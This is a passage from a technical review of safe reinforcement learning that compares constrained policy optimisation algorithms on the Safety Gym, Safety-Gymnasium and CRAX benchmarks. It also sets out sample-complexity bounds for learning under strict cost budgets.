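CPO kept more than three quarters of PPO's return, but only by exceeding its budget. It failed to stay fully within budget in nearly every environment, while the multiplier methods stayed within theirs more or less reliably. In 2017, CPO had kept closer to its budget than a multiplier method, and OpenAI described the new finding as overturning a previous result.

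Ray and colleagues blame approximation errors in CPO, and infer that their environments are harder than those it was tested on before. The difference between the two designs makes their explanation plausible. CPO predicts how the next update will change cost, and if the prediction is wrong in the same way every time, the agent can stay over budget indefinitely. A multiplier rises as long as measured cost exceeds the budget, without relying on a prediction, so it eventually becomes large enough to outweigh a persistent error.

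Two differences in set-up may also have hurt CPO. Ray and colleagues left out the learned safety margin that CPO had used in most of the 2017 experiments. The missing margin is probably not the main cause, since CPO came close to its limit without one in the earlier test on the ant. The starting policy may matter more. In *Lyapunov Barrier Policy Optimization*, Sikchi, Zhou and Held (2021) reran CPO on 12 of the Safety Gym environments, starting from policies they had first trained only to avoid cost. Their results differed significantly from those of 2019, and they attribute the difference to the safe start.

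Even with a safe start, CPO did not reliably stay within budget. On the level 1 Goal task with Point, 79 per cent of the policies that CPO ran during training were over budget, and it finished with 45 per cent of PPO's return.

Sikchi and colleagues suspected that CPO stays near its budget mainly through its recovery step, which reduces cost and ignores reward. They tested this with a crude algorithm that pursues only reward while the latest policy is within budget and only reduces cost while it is not. This algorithm had a higher return than CPO on six of the eight Point and Car tasks, but CPO had a smaller share of unsafe policies on seven. They conclude that recovery alone is enough to explain CPO's performance. Their results support the weaker claim that recovery explains much of it, and that CPO's more careful updates improve compliance somewhat but lower return.

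Multiplier methods tend to exceed the budget during training. In the same experiments, PPO-Lagrangian's policies were over budget between 34 and 90 per cent of the time, depending on the task.

### The robot that did not learn to walk safely

The most extreme result was with Doggo. Unconstrained PPO learned to walk it to its targets. PPO-Lagrangian, trained for the same 100 million steps, scored 0.0, and TRPO-Lagrangian scored 0.054. CPO scored 0.552, but with more excess cost than PPO, so it wasn't walking safely. Each score is an average over 18 runs, so bad luck is unlikely to explain the low ones.

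A robot could earn a return of about zero by standing still or by wandering aimlessly, because the reward measures progress towards targets. The constrained algorithms managed several of the Point tasks, and robots trained with ordinary reinforcement learning learned to walk, so Ray and colleagues conclude that the constrained algorithms struggled to learn safe locomotion.

One explanation is that the constraint kept the robot from learning to steer. A robot that has just begun to walk cannot yet steer, so its first successful steps take it into hazards. Cost rises before the robot earns much reward, the multiplier rises in response, and the robot learns to avoid moving. It then never gets the practice it needs to learn to steer. Something similar may have happened to the ant in the 2017 circle task when its fixed penalty was too high. If this is right, Doggo's constrained agents failed to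 find a behaviour that the budget would have allowed, like the agent in the introduction that never saw the bridge.

The results from Sikchi and colleagues partly fit this account. They gave five safety methods 20 million steps each on Doggo's Goal and Push tasks, again with a budget of 25. On the level 1 Goal task, unconstrained PPO earned 38.76. CPO earned 0.14 and their own method 0.28, and neither ever ran a policy that exceeded the budget. Both had started from a policy trained only to avoid cost, and apparently neither moved far from it.

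PPO-Lagrangian failed differently on that task. About 90 per cent of its policies were over budget, and it finished with a return of −0.65. The agent had plenty of unsafe experience and still did not learn to reach its targets, so staying within its limits cannot explain the failure. Its penalty may have outweighed the reward.

Sikchi and colleagues attribute the poor Doggo results to an inherent trade-off between reward and cost in these environments. If so, the loss was unavoidable, because no policy with a cost of 25 could earn much reward. But the failure of five algorithms doesn't show that no good policy exists. Sikchi and colleagues make a similar argument about Point's level 2 Goal task, where training on cost alone did not produce a safe policy. Yet in the same experiments, about two thirds of the policies that their own method ran on that task were within budget, so the limit could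 evidently be met at least some of the time.

The other main explanation is poor tuning. Ray and colleagues set their algorithms' parameters by hand and warn against treating the results as the best each algorithm could do. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel soon gave this explanation some support in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (2020). They used multiplier methods to train Doggo from random policies on the level 2 Goal task with a budget of 50 and on the level 1 Button task with budgets from 50 to 200. Their agents earned substantial returns, including some trained with an ordinary multiplier.

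The multiplier's learning rate made a large difference. On the Button task with a budget of 200, Stooke and colleagues compared an ordinary multiplier at a moderate learning rate with one that adjusted a hundred times faster. The faster one controlled cost well, but it swung between extremes, so some updates focused almost entirely on cost and others almost entirely on reward. The agent's long-term return was lower. A setting unrelated to the budget or the task can therefore reduce Doggo's return.

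This makes it hard to argue that a cost budget by itself prevents a legged robot from learning to walk. But the smallest budget Stooke and colleagues used with Doggo was 50, not 25. They also gave their agents larger networks with a memory of earlier observations, and updated the policies about every 13,000 steps instead of every 60,000. We can't tell how much of the improvement came from these training changes and how much from the looser budget.

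I think training explains the low returns better than an inherent trade-off does, because the same kind of algorithm went from nothing to useful returns on a densely cluttered level when the budget only doubled. A more direct test would be to teach Doggo to walk without a constraint and then train it down to a cost of 25. If it kept a good part of its return, the 2019 agents must have missed a policy that was available to them. If it lost nearly everything, the budget would be the more likely cause, although a poor algorithm could also make Doggo lose its ability to walk as it reduced the cost.

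### How much of the loss was avoidable

The same difficulty affects the other robots. Nobody knows the constrained optimum for the Safety Gym tasks, so the scores can't show how much of the lost return was unavoidable.

Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, came closer to an answer for Point. They used versions of the tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a successor to Safety Gym. For each task, they trained PPO agents with 25 different fixed multipliers, from 0.1 to 10, and plotted return against cost to estimate the best return available at each level of cost. They also trained agents with an ordinary adjustable multiplier, using ten seeds and 35 million steps, three and a half times as many as Point had in 2019. The adjustable multiplier gave these results on level 1.

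| Point task | Return with a budget of 10 | Actual cost | Return with a budget of 25 | Actual cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 6.62 | 9.06 | 22.83 | 25.52 |
| Button | 0.47 | 7.78 | 5.59 | 26.73 |
| Push | 0.59 | 8.88 | 4.38 | 25.35 |

With a cost budget of 25, the Goal agent loses little return. It reached 22.83, close to the 23.80 reached by an agent with a well-chosen fixed multiplier at about the same cost. A variant that exceeded the budget, with a cost of 30.84, reached only 24.73. Tightening the budget from 25 to 10 reduces the return by about 70 per cent, or roughly one unit of return for each additional unsafe step the agent has to avoid.

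In the Button task, a budget of 25 is already severe. Agents under this budget earned less than 6, while agents that incurred costs of around 100 earned more than 20. The conventional limit of 25 is therefore mild in some tasks and harsh in others, so an average over tasks partly reflects how harsh the limit is in each. Spoor and colleagues therefore recommend choosing cost limits separately for each task and testing more than one.

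For the Goal task, these figures suggest that a large loss at a budget of 25 would be mostly due to the algorithm. For Button, much of the loss is probably due to the budget. This is uncertain because the estimate depends on what PPO agents learned. If there is a way to press buttons at low cost that none of them found, the true optimum is higher than the estimate. The study also doesn't include Doggo, where this possibility matters most.

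### Unsafe steps as training data

All of these agents were allowed to have accidents and learned from them. A Point agent that exactly met its safety limit throughout its 10,000 training episodes would have spent 250,000 steps doing something unsafe, and a Doggo agent would have spent 2.5 million. The multiplier methods could exceed these totals, since they complied more reliably at the end of training than earlier.

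The algorithms Ray and colleagues tested, PPO, TRPO and CPO, learn from the latest batch of experience and then discard it. If an agent stopped touching hazards altogether, its new data would contain no examples of contact with them, and the training signal for avoiding them would fade. The researchers conclude that methods without a memory of past experience or a model of the environment have to keep encountering unsafe events to learn about them, so they considered methods with either one especially promising.

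The benchmark therefore measures how agents explore when some accidents are allowed. It doesn't measure how they would do if none were allowed, and setting the accident budget to zero would not be a good way to find out. The agents begin without knowing which actions are unsafe, so they would exceed that budget in their first episodes and then try to learn caution from fewer and fewer examples.

Accidents in Safety Gym also have unusually little effect on agents that ignore cost. A robot can drive through a hazard and continue towards its target at full speed, with no damage and no interruption to its training. Unconstrained PPO's return, the baseline against which the other algorithms appear to lose so much, includes the benefit of those shortcuts. If hazards could disable a robot, an agent that ignored cost would lose reward too, and the gap might be much smaller.

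## Better algorithms and newer benchmarks since Safety Gym

The multiplier methods of 2019 kept between a quarter and a third of PPO's return. Some of that loss was unavoidable under the budget, and the rest came from agents failing to find better policies within it. One way to separate the two is to train several algorithms on the same task with the same budget and number of steps. If one finishes within budget with a higher return than another, the difference was avoidable. Scores from different suites aren't comparable because the newer suites changed the robots and layouts, so each comparison below uses results from one set of experiments.

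### Why multipliers swing, and how to damp them

An ordinary multiplier responds to the total of past errors, which makes it late. Let $e=J_c(\pi)-d$ be the excess of cost over budget, and let $\lambda^*$ be the multiplier at which cost would stay constant. Suppose that cost falls at a rate $a$ for each unit by which the multiplier exceeds $\lambda^*$, and that the multiplier grows at a rate $K_I$ for each unit of excess cost. Then

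$$\dot e=-a(\lambda-\lambda^*),\qquad \dot\lambda=K_I\,e\qquad\Rightarrow\qquad \ddot e=-aK_I\,e .$$

This is the equation of a spring without friction. The multiplier keeps rising as long as cost is over budget, so it peaks just as cost reaches the budget. By then it is far too high and pushes cost well below the budget before coming down again. With $a=1$ and $K_I=0.01$, cost swings above and below the budget about once every 63 updates and never settles.

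Stooke and colleagues borrowed a remedy from control engineering, the proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller. It sets the multiplier to

$$\lambda=\max\left(0,\;K_P\,e+K_I\!\int\! e\,dt+K_D\,\dot e\right).$$

The integral term is the old multiplier. The proportional term responds to the present excess and disappears as soon as cost returns to the budget. With those two terms, the equation becomes $\ddot e+aK_P\,\dot e+aK_I\,e=0$, which describes a spring with friction. In the example, $K_P=0.2$ is enough to stop the swings. The derivative term responds to rising cost, even before the agent exceeds its budget. It might have helped the ant from the 2017 circle task, whose cost jumped when it learned to run.

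PID control seems to steady the cost. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found in *Safety-Gymnasium* that PID agents went far above the cost limit less often than ordinary multiplier agents, with similar rewards during training.

The PID version did not reliably raise the final return. On the level 1 Goal task with the Car robot, Ji and colleagues' PPO-Lagrangian agent earned 43 per cent of PPO's return and stayed well under the cost limit, while the PID version earned 3 per cent and its cost was two and a half times the limit. The PID controller has three gains to tune, whereas the ordinary multiplier has one learning rate, so there are more ways to tune the controller badly.

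### Safety-Gymnasium and the walking robot

Safety-Gymnasium rebuilt Safety Gym on a maintained physics engine. It added two robots, more realistic camera images, new tasks such as running under a speed limit, and tasks in which several agents control parts of one body. Ji and colleagues also smoothed the movement of the Point and Car robots and released a library of 16 safe learning algorithms.

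They compared their versions of the older algorithms with the code that OpenAI had released alongside Safety Gym. On a task where a humanoid has to keep below a speed limit, PPO-Lagrangian earned 72 per cent of PPO's return with the new code and 7 per cent with the old, and both agents stayed within a budget of 25. The gap was similar for CPO, which earned 71 per cent with the new code and 5 per cent with the old. On Point's level 1 Goal task, however, OpenAI's PPO-Lagrangian earned more than the new version and stayed within its budget, while the new version exceeded it. Implementation details can therefore matter more than the choice of algorithm.

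The Doggo results are more encouraging than those from 2019, but only on some tasks. The table shows each agent's return on level 1 as a share of PPO's and, in brackets, its cost as a multiple of the limit.

| Doggo task | PPO-Lagrangian | TRPO-Lagrangian | PID | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 0.77 (0.46) | 0.67 (1.37) | 0.82 (2.16) | 0.66 (1.22) |
| Push | 0.09 (0.00) | 0.53 (0.78) | 0.32 (0.44) | 0.46 (0.00) |
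| Goal | 0.05 (0.00) | 0.18 (0.69) | 0.00 (0.00) | 0.30 (0.50) |
| Button | 0.01 (0.03) | 0.00 (1.27) | 0.01 (0.07) | 0.00 (0.15) |

In the Circle task, PPO-Lagrangian achieved three quarters of PPO's return at less than half the permitted cost, so a four-legged robot can learn to walk under a cost limit. In the Goal task, PPO-Lagrangian achieved almost no return and incurred no cost, while CPO achieved six times as much return at half the permitted cost. PPO-Lagrangian had failed to find a better policy within the limit, so at least a quarter of PPO's return was lost because of the algorithm, not the limit.

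The difference between Circle and Goal may come from when the robot first meets danger. In Circle, only crossing a boundary counts as unsafe, so the robot can move clumsily inside it until it has learned to steer. In Goal, hazards are scattered between the robot and its target, and its clumsy early steps are likely to hit them. This fits the earlier explanation of Doggo's failure, that the penalty rises before the robot has had enough practice. No algorithm in this comparison solved Button within the limit, so either that is impossible or these algorithms failed to find a solution.

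In the speed-limit tasks, PPO-Lagrangian cut cost by 98 per cent and return by 45 per cent. The other safe algorithms earned similar returns. Since the unconstrained agent earns its reward by running too fast, most of the lost return probably comes from the constraint itself.

### Learning from imagined accidents

Ray and colleagues had hoped for better results from agents with a memory or a model of their surroundings. LAMBDA and SafeDreamer are two agents with a model. Each uses real experience to train a network, called a world model, to predict its next observation, reward and cost. The agent then practises inside the model, starting from situations it has actually met. It tries a policy for several imagined steps and uses the total predicted reward and cost to adjust the policy.

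A collision in the model harms nobody, and one recorded collision can teach the agent about many similar approaches to the same obstacle. But if the agent has never touched a vase, the model may wrongly predict that driving through vases is safe, and the agent will discover the error only in the real environment. LAMBDA tries to reduce this danger by considering several plausible models and being pessimistic about safety and optimistic about reward. This encourages the agent to explore where reward is uncertain and discourages exploration where safety is uncertain.

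The comparisons in this section tested only agents without a world model, so they cannot show whether imagined practice would help Doggo.

Storing and reusing past experience gave no general advantage over a long training run in *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026). The paper compared PPO-Lagrangian with SAC-Lagrangian, which stores its last million steps and reuses each step about 16 times. Both trained for 500 million steps on four tasks with a cost limit of 25. SAC-Lagrangian stayed within the limit on all four. It earned more reward than PPO-Lagrangian when a humanoid had to move under a low ceiling (4,988 against 2,719), but less on Point's Goal task and on a speed-limit task for an ant. Its costs on those two tasks were only 5.4 and 0.4, so it was more cautious than the limit required.

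### Correcting by the right amount

Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, attribute part of the multiplier's problems to the fact that it doesn't account for how sharply cost responds to a change in the policy. Suppose two policies both exceed their budget by 10. Moving the network's parameters one unit in the best direction cuts the first policy's cost by 20 and the second's by 2, so the first needs to move 0.5 units and the second 5. An ordinary multiplier scales its push with the slope, so it pushes the first policy ten times as hard, although that policy has a tenth as far to go.

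Constraint-Sensitive Policy Optimization (CSPO) keeps the multiplier and adds a correction. Write $g$ for the predicted excess cost and $\nabla g$ for its slope. The total weight on cost becomes

$$\lambda_{\text{eff}}=\lambda+\alpha\,\frac{\max(0,g)}{\|\nabla g\|^2},$$

where $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the excess that the correction aims to remove. With $\alpha=1$, the extra term would move the two policies by 0.5 and 5 units, as required. It vanishes once the policy is within budget, so CSPO has the same constrained optimum as before.

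C-TRPO (Milosevic, Müller and Scherf, 2025) adds a barrier to the measure of distance between policies, so that the trust region contains only safe policies.

Belouadah and colleagues ran these methods on Safety-Gymnasium for 10 million steps with five seeds and a cost limit of 25. The table gives returns for the navigation tasks, with costs in brackets, averaged over roughly the last fifth of training.

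| Task | PPO-Lagrangian | PID | CPO | C-TRPO | CSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Goal | 21.78 (22.0) | 6.36 (25.1) | 22.58 (26.9) | 19.34 (24.8) | 23.79 (23.7) |
| Car Goal | 27.70 (26.8) | 6.23 (24.6) | 26.67 (27.4) | 23.07 (28.3) | 27.11 (24.0) |
| Point Button | 9.05 (24.1) | 1.39 (24.0) | 7.02 (25.0) | 6.50 (28.9) | 10.15 (24.4) |
| Car Button | 0.52 (25.8) | −1.36 (32.7) | 0.85 (33.3) | 0.65 (34.8) | 0.70 (23.4) |

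CSPO, from 2026, is the only one of the five that stayed within budget on all four tasks. On the two Point tasks, its returns are only about 10 per cent above those of PPO-Lagrangian, a 2019 algorithm run here in current code, and the confidence intervals overlap on Point Goal. Belouadah and colleagues chose a value of $\alpha$ for each family of tasks, which may have given their method a small advantage.

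PID did badly at navigation, but in the same experiments it beat PPO-Lagrangian by 1,579 to 607 when a one-legged hopper had to obey a speed limit. Its failure at navigation is therefore specific to those tasks or settings, and isn't evidence against damping in general.

### What CRAX measured

Tomilin and colleagues built CRAX to run on graphics processors, and it simulates 25 to 180 times as many steps per second as Safety-Gymnasium at its fastest. Their whole evaluation took two weeks on one processor and would have taken nearly a year with the older suite. This speed let them train every agent for 500 million steps with ten seeds. In their tests, the average margin of error on a final score fell from about 40 per cent with three seeds, the number Ray and colleagues used for each environment, to 22 per cent with five.

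CRAX has eight tasks. The Point robot moves to goals, pushes a block or circles an arena. A humanoid runs under a speed limit or moves beneath a low ceiling. A two-legged walker steps between hazards, a six-legged spider walks with some of its feet off the ground, and a two-jointed arm reaches for targets. Each task has three difficulty levels.

The budget was 25 throughout. Besides unconstrained PPO, Tomilin and colleagues tested seven safe methods:

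- PPOCost subtracts cost from reward at a fixed rate.
- PPO-Lagrangian and its PID version adjust a multiplier.
- PPOSauté shows the agent how much of its budget remains.
- P3O raises a penalty while the agent is over budget.
- FOCOPS limits each change of policy, as CPO does, but with simpler calculations.
- CRPO improves reward while the agent is within budget and reduces cost otherwise, much like the crude algorithm that Sikchi and colleagues tested against CPO.

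A method wins a task if it earns the highest return among methods whose cost is below the budget of 25. The table lists the methods by total wins, with eight tasks at each level, and gives the percentage of tasks on which each method met the budget.

| Method | Total wins | Wins, level 1 | Wins, level 2 | Wins, level 3 | Within budget overall (%) | Level 1 (%) | Level 2 (%) | Level 3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
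| P3O | 8 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 71 | 62 | 75 | 75 |
| FOCOPS | 6 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 83 | 75 | 88 | 88 |
| CRPO | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 58 | 75 | 62 | 38 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 96 | 88 | 100 | 100 |
| PPO | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 12 | 25 | 12 | 0 |
| PID | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 79 | 100 | 50 | 88 |
| PPOCost | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 50 | 88 | 38 | 25 |
| PPOSauté | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 25 | 38 | 25 | 12 |

No method is best at everything. P3O has the most wins but exceeds its budget on more than a quarter of the tasks. PPO-Lagrangian almost always stays within its budget but rarely wins. FOCOPS is strong at navigation, but agents trained with it barely learn to walk.

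The scoring makes some differences look larger than they are. On Point's level 1 Goal task, FOCOPS had the highest return, 37.2, but lost to PPO-Lagrangian, which had 34.3, because its cost of 25.1 was slightly over the budget. A method that aims exactly at the budget will sometimes exceed it. On the spider's hardest level, P3O won with a return of 0.1 because all the other methods that stayed within the budget earned 0.0.

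Agents did worse when Tomilin and colleagues replaced their sensor readings with camera images of 64 by 64 pixels. On five of the eight tasks, none of the four methods tested learned anything useful. One of the four was unconstrained PPO, so the constraint cannot be the cause. On the three Point tasks, every method got less reward than it did with sensors, and the safe methods had more difficulty staying within budget.

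They also trained PPO-Lagrangian with budgets of 15, 25 and 35. It adapted to each budget, but lowering the budget from 25 to 15 reduced the return by much more than raising it from 25 to 35 increased it. The direction of this result is expected in theory. An agent that may choose at random between two policies at the start of each episode can reach any average of their costs and returns, so raising the budget never increases the best possible return by more than lowering it by the same amount reduces it. The size of the difference depends on the task, and part of it could be due to the algorithm performing worse under tight limits.

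### Tuning and exploration

Settings unrelated to safety had a large effect on return. PPO's clipping parameter controls how far one update can shift the probability of an action. Lowering it from 0.3 to 0.1 raised PPO-Lagrangian's return on Point's level 1 Push task from 25.3 to 81.2, while cost stayed at about 25. Unconstrained PPO, with the original setting and more training, reached a return of only 64.5 on that task, at a cost of 228. Most of the loss in return that a reader would have attributed to the constraint came from poor tuning. A better setting would probably help unconstrained PPO too, so these results don't show that the constraint doesn't reduce return.

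The bonus for random behaviour affects exploration more directly. On the Push task, PPO-Lagrangian's return was 4.7 without a bonus, 25.3 with the standard bonus and 70.1 with four times that bonus. The final costs were 24.6, 24.6 and 25.0. All three agents had the same cost budget, so those that explored less had evidently missed ways of pushing the block that stayed within it. But the larger bonus lowered FOCOPS's return from 50.3 to 29.3.

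These sweeps used three seeds, so the exact figures are uncertain. The threefold difference is less likely to be due to chance, because it is large and also appeared with the PID version.

### Counting violations during training

The wins in CRAX are for agents that have finished training. To measure safety during training, Tomilin and colleagues averaged the amount by which cost exceeded the budget and divided it by the budget. Unlike the cost rate from Safety Gym, this measure counts only cost above the budget. With a budget of 25, an agent whose successive policies alternate between costs of 50 and 0 scores 0.5, while one that stays at 25 scores 0.

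They applied this measure to four methods on level 1. P3O learned fastest on average, but it had the most excess cost on every task except Point's Circle. In the humanoid speed-limit task, its average cost during training was more than twice the budget, although its final cost was below 20. The PID version exceeded the budget by less than PPO-Lagrangian did on every task where either went over, which confirms what Ji and colleagues found about damping.

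Belouadah and colleagues instead counted how often an agent exceeded its cost budget and how many rounds of training it took to get back within it. The ant trained with CSPO needed 3.6 to 5.3 rounds on average, depending on how steeply cost responded to its policy. A round has 20,000 steps, so the average recovery took up to 105,000 steps. They counted violations only after the first 30 per cent of training, which leaves out the period when an agent knows least about what is dangerous.

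Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024) argue in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* that a long stay in a forbidden area is worse than many brief touches at its edge, and that the brief touches teach the agent more about where the edge is. They propose a measure called the expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC), which is based on the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps in each episode, as a fraction of the episode's length. They take the highest fraction from each batch of episodes and, in their experiments, average the worst tenth of batches within each third of training.

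On Point's Circle task, the new measure, EMCC, reverses the order given by the cost rate. TRPO-Lagrangian had a lower cost rate than SAC-Lagrangian (0.17 versus 0.33) but a higher EMCC in the last third of training (0.58 versus 0.21). Eckel and colleagues take this as evidence that the cost rate is too simple a measure of safety.

The comparison is flawed, however, because TRPO-Lagrangian collected 20 episodes in each batch on this task and SAC-Lagrangian only one, and the worst of 20 episodes will usually be worse than a single one. If 5 per cent of each agent's episodes contained a long unsafe run, about 64 per cent of TRPO-Lagrangian's batches would include one, against 5 per cent of SAC-Lagrangian's. SAC-Lagrangian also finished with a cost of 182, seven times its budget, so the shortness of its unsafe runs is weak evidence of safety. EMCC is more informative alongside the cost rate than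 in place of it, and the batches need to be the same size.

Another approach restricts how often an episode exceeds the cost limit. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, extend CPO to do this using only the average and standard deviation of episode costs. To guarantee that at most 10 per cent of episodes exceed the limit, whatever the distribution of costs, they require the average to be at least three standard deviations below the limit. With a limit of 25 and a standard deviation of 5, the average could be at most 10. Spoor and colleagues found that such a reduction in average cost cut return by about 70 per cent on Point's Goal task, so making violations rarer may greatly reduce return.

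### Which losses shrank

Level 3 of CRAX gives the clearest estimate of how much return better algorithms can recover, because all methods there had the same budget and training time.

| Level 3 task | Unconstrained PPO | PPO-Lagrangian | Best return within budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point Goal | 25.7 | 7.0 | 56.0 (P3O) |
| Point Push | 49.5 | 5.8 | 40.8 (FOCOPS) |
| Point Circle | 127.5 | 53.5 | 57.7 (FOCOPS) |
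| Arm reaching | 206.2 | 18.5 | 125.4 (FOCOPS) |
| Walker among hazards | 11,024.5 | 2,076.2 | 4,302.8 (PPOCost) |
| Humanoid speed limit | 2,583.0 | 844.1 | 902.5 (PID) |
| Humanoid low ceiling | 3,868.4 | 1,983.7 | 2,753.3 (P3O) |
| Spider on two feet | 15.6 | 0.0 | 0.1 (P3O) |

Across the eight tasks, PPO-Lagrangian kept a median of 23 per cent of PPO's return, while the best compliant method for each task kept a median of 53 per cent. The second figure overstates how well these methods would do in practice, since nobody knows in advance which one will suit a task, but it shows that policies with higher returns existed within the budget. Much of PPO-Lagrangian's loss on these tasks was therefore due to the algorithm and its settings.

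On Point Goal, P3O's return was more than twice PPO's. Many hazards on this level are solid, so an agent that ignores them may keep getting stuck. Safety Gym's scores use unconstrained PPO's return as the unit, but this result shows that it is not an upper limit. The exact ratio may be unreliable, because P3O's return was higher here than on the easier level 1.

The loss remained large in Point Circle and the humanoid speed-limit task. In Point Circle, much of it is probably unavoidable because the permitted area is small and an unconstrained agent's best path lies outside it. The cause is less clear in the humanoid task, where CRPO earned a return of 2,846 at a cost of 36, three times the return of any agent that stayed within the budget of 25. Either the extra 11 units of cost allow a much higher return, or the compliant agents missed a fast gait that would have met the budget with slightly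 more restraint.

Better algorithms have done less to reduce accidents during training. In CRAX, P3O had the highest final return but also exceeded its budget the most while learning. CRAX scored these early violations separately and did not disqualify P3O for them. An agent that had to stay within budget from its first episode might not have found the same policies, but CRAX did not test this.

On the spider's hardest level, it is allowed to touch the ground with only its two middle feet. PPO, which ignored this rule, earned a reward of 15.6 at a cost of 136, while every agent that complied earned almost nothing. Walking this way may be impossible. If it is possible, seven safe methods failed to learn how in 500 million steps.

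## How many more samples a strict constraint requires

Benchmark experiments compare the returns that agents reach after a fixed amount of training. Sample-complexity bounds instead give the amount of experience a learner needs to find a policy of a given quality. Any extra experience that a constraint requires is therefore only a delay, because the final reward is the same to within a small tolerance.

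### Strict feasibility, relaxed feasibility and the Slater constant

Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, studied agents that learn by acting in repeated episodes of $H$ steps, in an environment with $S$ states and $A$ actions. Reward and cost lie between 0 and 1 at every step, so neither can total more than $H$ in an episode. The tolerance $\varepsilon$ is how far the final policy's expected return may fall below the constrained optimum. For example, if $H=100$, returns range from 0 to 100, and $\varepsilon=1$ allows an expected return one unit below the optimum.

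Under relaxed feasibility, the final policy's expected cost may also exceed the cost budget $d$ by the tolerance $\varepsilon$, whereas strict feasibility requires it to be at most $d$. In both cases, the learner only has to succeed with high probability, because its data could always be unrepresentative.

The number of episodes under strict feasibility depends on the Slater constant, which is the gap between the budget and the cost of the safest policy:

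$$\zeta=d-\min_\pi J_c(\pi).$$

If the budget is 25 and the safest policy has an expected cost of 5, then $\zeta=20$. The safest policy doesn't have to earn any reward, so a policy that keeps a robot standing still may determine $\zeta$. In the two-route example from the introduction, the long route has no cost and the budget is 0.25, so $\zeta=0.25$. Cost is never negative, so $\zeta$ can't be larger than the budget.

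### The ratio between strict and relaxed learning

In *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022) settled the question for learners with a simulator. Such a learner can sample the next state for any state and action without first having to reach that state. The paper uses a discount factor $\gamma$ instead of a fixed episode length, so $1/(1-\gamma)$ replaces $H$. Liu and colleagues obtained the corresponding results without a simulator. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the two sets of bounds are as follows.

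| Setting | Relaxed feasibility | Strict feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator, counted in samples | $\dfrac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2}$ | $\dfrac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^5\varepsilon^2\zeta^2}$ |
| Learning by acting, counted in episodes | $\dfrac{SAH^3}{\varepsilon^2}$ | $\dfrac{SAH^5}{\varepsilon^2\zeta^2}$ |

The relaxed bounds are the same as the best possible ones for problems with no constraint. A designer who can accept a small violation therefore needs no extra samples, at least to this level of precision and on the hardest problems.

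Strict feasibility multiplies the number of episodes by $H^2/\zeta^2$. The number of states, the number of actions and the tolerance all cancel. For episodes of 100 steps, the ratio is:

| Slater constant $\zeta$ | Room under the budget per step | Strict episodes for each relaxed episode |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 1 |
| 20 | 0.2 | 25 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 100 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 10,000 |

In the top row, the budget is so large that no policy could exceed it, so the delay disappears. Halving the room under the budget makes learning take four times as long.

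The ratio depends only on the room per step, $\zeta/H$. Wei, Li and Yang (2025), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs*, found the same pattern in tasks that run indefinitely instead of in episodes. They measure $\zeta$ as a long-run average per step, and in their bounds strict feasibility multiplies the number of samples needed by $1/\zeta^2$.

Since $\zeta$ cannot exceed the budget, a tight budget makes the ratio large even when a perfectly safe policy exists. Safety Gym's usual budget of 25 in 1,000 steps is 0.025 per step, so the ratio would be at least 1,600 if the theorem covered such tasks. With a budget of zero, $\zeta$ is also zero, and the bound gives no finite number of episodes.

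The number of extra samples that strict feasibility requires may grow with the number of constraints. *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (Buckley, Papathanasiou and Spanopoulos, 2025) extends the simulator result to any number of constraints. Its bound grows linearly with the number of constraints under relaxed feasibility and with the cube of that number under strict feasibility, so going from one constraint to three multiplies the relaxed bound by 3 and the strict bound by 27. These are upper bounds, and a better algorithm or proof might reduce them.

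### Why the safety margin has to shrink

A learner estimates a policy's cost from limited data, so the estimate is slightly wrong. If it picks the best policy whose estimated cost equals the budget $d$, the true cost may be a little higher. Under strict feasibility, it must instead aim for a cost of $d-\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is a safety margin larger than the likely error.

Aiming lower reduces the return, and the Slater constant limits by how much. Take the optimal policy and, with probability $\Delta/\zeta$ at the start of each episode, use the safest policy instead. The safest policy costs at least $\zeta$ less than the budget, so the expected cost of this mixture is at most

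$$\left(1-\frac{\Delta}{\zeta}\right)d+\frac{\Delta}{\zeta}\,(d-\zeta)=d-\Delta .$$

The switch loses at most $H$ units of reward when it happens, so it lowers the expected return by at most $H\Delta/\zeta$. To keep that loss to half the tolerance, Liu and colleagues set

$$\Delta=\frac{\zeta\varepsilon}{2H}.$$

With $H=100$ and $\varepsilon=1$, the margin is 0.1 when $\zeta=20$ and 0.05 when $\zeta=10$. A relaxed learner can tolerate an error in cost of about $\varepsilon$, while a strict one needs an error smaller by a factor of about $H/\zeta$. Sampling error falls with the square root of the number of samples, so the strict learner needs about $(H/\zeta)^2$ times as many samples.

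This shows only that one method needs the extra data, but Vaswani and colleagues also proved that every method needs it on some problems. They explain why with a choice between two options. The risky one earns $H$ but exceeds the budget by $\zeta$, while the cautious one earns nothing and stays $\zeta$ under the budget. The best policy chooses each half the time and earns $H/2$.

A small error in estimating cost reduces the reward far more when there is little room under the budget. Suppose $H=100$ and the learner overestimates the cost of the cautious option by one unit. When $\zeta=20$, it chooses that option 51.3 per cent of the time and loses 1.3 units of reward. When $\zeta=10$, it loses 2.6 units. When $\zeta=1$, it estimates that the cautious option only just meets the budget, so it never takes the risky one and gets a reward of 0 instead of 50.

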